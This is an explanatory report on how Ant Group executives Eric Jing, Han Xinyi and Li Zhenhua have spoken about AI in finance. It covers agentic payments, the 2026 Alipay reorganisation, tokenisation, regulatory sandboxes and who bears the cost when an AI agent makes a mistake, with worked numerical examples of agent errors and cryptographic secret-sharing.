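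Han also said the industry had to settle who authorises an agent's purchase, who controls the risk and who bears responsibility. The report of his speech doesn't include his answers. Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for an inconvenient time. The user asked for a flight, the airline supplied one and Alipay made the payment correctly, so each could reasonably refuse to cover the loss.

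### Han on growth and jobs

Two days earlier, Han had said that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and that this would support lasting economic growth only if it led to continuing output. He also said that companies using AI merely to cut costs could create new problems by replacing existing work without creating new demand.

He was sceptical of reserving jobs for humans, though he thought it reasonable for work that carries ethical responsibility, such as court rulings. He warned that protecting existing jobs by government order could make the economy less productive. He preferred training, cheaper AI tools for small businesses, and better redistribution and social security. Ant sells such tools, so that part of his proposal suits the company, but support for displaced workers would mostly depend on governments.

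### The 2026 reorganisation

On 21 September 2026 Han merged the Alipay and Digital Payment groups with Zhima Credit, Ant's credit-scoring business. Wu Minzhi, Ant's chief people officer, became president of the combined Alipay Business Group and kept her existing job, according to Yicai Global's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout*. The merger reversed the division Han had made less than two years earlier.

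A practical argument for the change was that an agent that shops for someone needs an app, a payment system and some way to establish trust, and Ant had spread these across three divisions. In his staff letter, quoted in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *螞蟻組建新支付寶事業群* (2026), Han wrote that he wanted every user to have an AI wallet and a personal assistant. He also wrote that Alipay had been working on AI payments and related products for three years, which would put the start of that work in Jing's time as chief executive.

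Wu made her first public appearance in the role in late November, at the launch of an Alipay assistant for cars. She said that AI had moved from conversation to "getting things done", according to ChinaTechNews' *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action* (2026).

### Jing's part and Han's

The evidence links Han to specific decisions, including both reorganisations, but shows only a more general role for Jing. He led Ant when it began building language models and adopted AI First, and Yicai credited his leadership with the company's expansion in AI. But a large technical team produced the Ling papers, and the accounts of Ah Fu, LingGuang and agentic payments don't attribute these projects to him.

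Jing still chairs the board that oversees Han. In June 2026 the board gained three independent directors, including He Xiaopeng, founder of the electric-car maker XPeng, and kept the AI scholar Zhang Hongjiang. Ant had spent a record 35 billion yuan on research and development the year before, including a lot on AI.

Shen (2026), in *Hard work and endurance*, identified Jing as chairman and Han as chief executive in June 2026. Jing was still chairman that December.

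## What Jing has said about AI and its risks

Jing made his main public remarks on AI between September 2023 and February 2026, mostly at finance conferences. There he talked mainly about what AI would do for payments, banks and small businesses. The accounts of these remarks are news stories, company press releases and a university summary. None is a full transcript, and some quote him in translation, so his exact wording shouldn't carry much weight.

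### The Bund conference, 2023

In September 2023 Jing spoke at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a Shanghai technology event that Ant helps to organise. According to the South China Morning Post story *CEO of fintech giant Ant Group pledges support for digital yuan*, he said that large language models would reshape many commercial activities, "like throwing a stone into a pool", and that people were already seeing "the first wave, such as replacing customer operations, marketing and sales".

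Peng (2023), in *Ant Group pivots on self-developed LLMs*, summarised the same speech without quoting it and included a comparison with the iPhone. Ant had good reason to take that comparison seriously, because smartphones had extended Alipay from website payments to payments almost anywhere.

"Replacing" was a frank word for an executive whose company was building these models. But neither account includes a timetable, an estimate of how many jobs would be lost, or a proposal for the workers affected. Han's 2026 proposals for training and social security went further.

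According to Peng's summary, Jing also expected privacy-preserving computation to become more prominent as people grew more concerned about privacy and security. This group of techniques lets organisations run calculations on their combined data without showing each other the data.

For example, suppose a customer owes three lenders 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 yuan, and the lenders want to know the total without revealing their own figures. Each lender splits its figure into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. In thousands, the splits might be 5 + 7 + 8, 12 + 4 + 14 and 21 + 19 + 10. Each lender then adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The first holds 5, 12 and 21, which makes 38, and the others get 30 and 32. The three results add up to 100, the correct total, although no lender has seen another's figure. Real systems choose the parts so that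 each one is useless by itself.

This would be useful to Ant, whose lending business depends on combining information from different sources. But it solves only part of the privacy problem, because the customer may never have agreed to the calculation, and a lender can still use the total unfairly.

At the same conference, He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said language models made it even harder to protect people from having their information collected and used without their consent, according to Shine's *Shanghai hosts flagship financial technology event* (2023). Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, warned there that generative AI systems can't convey how uncertain their answers are. This is a serious problem in finance, where a wrong answer stated with confidence can cost someone their savings.

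Two months later, Jing told the Singapore FinTech Festival that Ant was sharing "AI-driven risk tech, credit tech and payment tech" with its partners, according to Cao's news story *Ant Group's chairman puts his faith in global expansion*. "Risk tech" most likely means software for catching fraud and bad loans, so Jing was presenting AI as a way to control risk rather than as a source of it.

### Hong Kong and Singapore, 2025

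On 3 November 2025 Jing, by then chairman but no longer chief executive, joined a panel at Hong Kong FinTech Week with Christopher Hui, the city's secretary for financial services and the treasury, and Fred Hu, founder of the investment firm Primavera Capital. The source for his remarks is Ant's press release, so the company chose which ones to publish.

Jing called finance "data-rich and language-heavy", which helps explain why language models might matter so much there. Banks hold a lot of numbers, but much of their work is explaining complicated products to people. He predicted "full AI account managers supported by agentic systems" in the "mid-term", without giving a date.

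He said the other major force changing finance was tokenisation, which means recording money or another asset as a digital unit on a shared ledger. An ordinary international payment may pass through several banks, each with its own records and opening hours. If the banks share a ledger, a single update can move the money at any time. Ant International tested this with HSBC and Standard Chartered in Project Ensemble, a Hong Kong trial, to help companies manage their cash across borders.

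Jing said the trend in tokenisation was for regulated institutions to exchange value more efficiently, "not for speculation". He later added that it could lower the minimum investment and allow trading around the clock. For instance, the owner of a building worth 10 million yuan could sell small investors 10,000 tokens at 1,000 yuan each. But easier trading doesn't necessarily make an investment safer. If a rumour spread at three in the morning, when nobody could sell the building, the tokens' price could fall far below the building's value.

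Jing spoke at the Singapore festival again on 14 November, according to another company press release, Treasury Today's *Ant Group Chairman Eric Jing outlines strategy for inclusive AI* (2025). This time he focused on small businesses that lack digital skills or a large staff. "Agentic AI will act like your COO, your CFO," he said, meaning the heads of operations and finance.

This idea is attractive for a shop that could never afford a finance chief, but the comparison fits a finance chief's tasks better than the responsibility. A finance chief, as Jing once was, also answers for the accounts. If software makes a bad forecast or pays the wrong person, the shop's owner still has to deal with the consequences.

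### Antom Copilot and Falcon

The Singapore press release describes two AI products from Ant International, which became independent of Ant Group in 2024. Antom Copilot helps merchants connect to payment systems and respond to chargebacks, in which the bank takes money back from the merchant after a customer disputes a card payment.

The company says Copilot cuts the time needed to connect a payment system by more than 90% and the time needed to handle chargebacks by 46%. It also says Copilot raises the share of chargeback disputes that merchants win by three percentage points.

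Speed improved much more than results did. The extra speed is still useful, because a small merchant may not contest a chargeback at all if it takes too long. However, the release doesn't describe how the company measured these figures or which merchants it included, and it gives no error rate.

Jing himself highlighted the other product, the Falcon Time-Series Transformer. It has 8.5 billion parameters and forecasts exchange rates and companies' cash needs. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, but this one works on sequences of numbers instead of words.

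Better forecasts can reduce the cost of hedging, which means paying for protection against changes in exchange rates. Suppose a company expects to need between $800,000 and $1.2 million next month. To be safe, it might buy protection for the full $1.2 million. If a better forecast narrows the range to between $950,000 and $1.05 million, it needs to buy protection for only $1.05 million. But if the forecast is wrong and the company needs $1.2 million, the remaining $150,000 is unprotected.

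The company claims that Falcon has "significantly improved accuracy", but the release gives no figure for the improvement. Readers therefore cannot tell from the release how much a customer would save or how often the model makes large errors.

### Four stages of agentic commerce

Jing gave his most detailed account of AI agents in a keynote speech on digital finance. The source is a summary of the speech by the university's business school, Peking University BiMBA's *Digital Finance in Practice & Future Outlook* (2026). He divided agentic commerce, in which AI agents help people buy and sell, into four stages:

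- Copilot: AI makes a recommendation and a person decides.
- Autopilot: AI acts alone within limits that a person has authorised.
- Multi-agent collaboration: an agent that deals with the customer coordinates several others.
- Human-machine symbiosis: agents become "living entities" closely integrated into the physical and digital worlds.

An invented example shows what changes along the way. A small clothing exporter in Ningbo owes $20,000 to a fabric supplier in Vietnam.

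With a copilot, the agent reads the invoice, checks it against the order, compares exchange rates and recommends paying on Thursday. The owner then reviews the recommendation and approves it. The main danger is that after 50 good recommendations, the owner may approve the next one without checking it, even if a fraudster has changed the bank account on the invoice.

With an autopilot, the owner approves a rule instead of each payment. The rule lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $25,000 at a time and $100,000 a month. If a supplier accidentally sends a $20,000 invoice twice under different numbers, the agent could pay $40,000 for one delivery without breaking either limit.

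With several agents, the exporter's main agent queries a shipping agent to check whether the fabric has arrived, then instructs a payment agent to send the money. Suppose the shipping agent reports that the container has reached port, and the main agent treats this as confirmation that the exporter has received the goods. The exporter then pays for fabric nobody has inspected. No person approved the exchange between the agents, and if different companies supplied them, it may be hard to establish who was at fault.

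The fourth stage is too vague for the same treatment. The summary leaves out what a living entity would do for the exporter and whether the exporter could overrule it. The phrase "living entities" may also come from the summary rather than from Jing.

An exporter would have good reason to use different stages for different payments, although the summary presents the stages as an evolution. Suppose the agent loses the money on one payment in 1,000, and a check by the owner costs $5 of working time and catches half of these errors. On a $20,000 payment, the average loss is $20, so the check saves $10, more than it costs. On a $200 payment, it saves only 10 cents. The exporter should therefore keep approving large payments and let the agent handle small ones, even if the technology would allow the agent to handle both.

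Jing also argued that payment systems would have to change as agents began to deal with each other. He suggested using blockchains, smart contracts and the digital renminbi, the electronic currency issued by China's central bank. A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that makes a payment when a condition is met. Jing had made a similar argument in 2023, when he called programmability the digital currency's biggest feature, the South China Morning Post reported.

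In the example, a smart contract could hold the exporter's $20,000 until the ledger showed that the fabric had arrived. This is an automated version of the escrow service that Alipay began with. It would protect the supplier from an exporter who refused to pay, but it wouldn't help with the mistake about the container, because the program would release the money based on the same false information.

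### The case for sandboxes

Jing's main answer to the risks of new financial technology is the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test a product under supervision and within limits. In Singapore, he said sandboxes gave companies the "clarity and certainty" to use new technology responsibly, and that Ant had improved products in them before launch. He also said "we cannot shy away from" the technology and that the right approach was "to get the benefits while keeping in mind the potential risks and challenges".

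At Peking University, Jing argued that sandboxes help regulators improve their rules in a controlled setting, bring banks, technology companies and regulators together, and train people who understand more than one field. The first argument is the strongest, because regulators who write rules for a product they have never seen in use may ban something harmless or miss a real danger. A trial gives them some evidence.

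A sandbox can reveal common problems while losses are still small. If an agent often misreads invoices from a particular country, or customers don't understand the limits they have set, a few hundred supervised payments will probably show it, and the company can fix the product before selling it widely.

Rare problems are much harder to find. If 1,000 test payments all go well, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 3,000 mistakes in a million payments. Criminals also have much more reason to attack a service with millions of customers than a small trial.

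Some dangers appear only when many people use the same system. One company that follows a forecasting model and buys dollars on Tuesday has no effect on the exchange rate, but if thousands follow the same model, their purchases could move the rate against all of them. Regulators would need to monitor a product after launch to catch such problems, and they would need the power to restrict it.

The examples in the press releases are also more about tokenisation than AI agents. In Singapore, Project Guardian tested tokenised money and international payments, while the AI programme, PathFin.ai, involved sharing knowledge about how companies use AI. The closest match to Jing's argument is Hong Kong's GenAI Sandbox, where Ant Digital Technologies, an Ant subsidiary, helps banks adopt AI agents and develops anti-fraud tools. Ant's press release gives no results from it.

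### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In the published accounts of these speeches, Jing doesn't explain who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. His autopilot stage suggests part of an answer because it relies on authorised limits. If the exporter's agent spent $30,000 when its limit was $25,000, the exporter would have a strong case against whoever supplied it. But the duplicate payment was within the limits, as many fraudulent payments would be.

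Han at least raised the issue in his September 2026 speech, as 第一财经 reported. The payment company could cover some of the losses, which would give it a reason to make agents more careful. In 2020, regulators wanted Ant to bear more of the risk on its loans for much the same reason. But a company that covered losses would probably charge higher fees or refuse to let agents make risky payments.

### Li Zhenhua on human values

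Li Zhenhua, who heads Ant Group's research institute, has been more specific than Jing about how AI could harm people. In July 2026 he told a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that the fundamental problem in governing AI was aligning it with human values. He proposed starting with broad principles, turning them into general rules and then writing detailed rules for each use, according to Caixin's news report *蚂蚁集团研究院院长李振华：让AI模型对齐人类价值伦理* (2026).

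Li used health AI as his example. A model can invent facts or give advice that nobody can explain, and it needs access to private health information. He also asked whether patients would understand the basis and risks of its advice, and whether doctors who relied on it too much would lose some of their skill.

He also warned that unbalanced training data could make a model less accurate for certain groups or for rare diseases. An average score can hide this. If 990 of 1,000 patients have common illnesses and ten have a rare one, a model that diagnoses every common case correctly and misses every rare one is still 99% accurate. Li's proposal for detailed rules for each use therefore makes sense, although the report includes no test results or minimum standards for Ant's own health app.

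Li's examples concern harm from products already in use. Some researchers also worry that people could lose control of much more capable AI systems, or that such systems could cause a catastrophe. The accounts of Jing's speeches don't mention either possibility, and a limited search under his name found no public statement about them.
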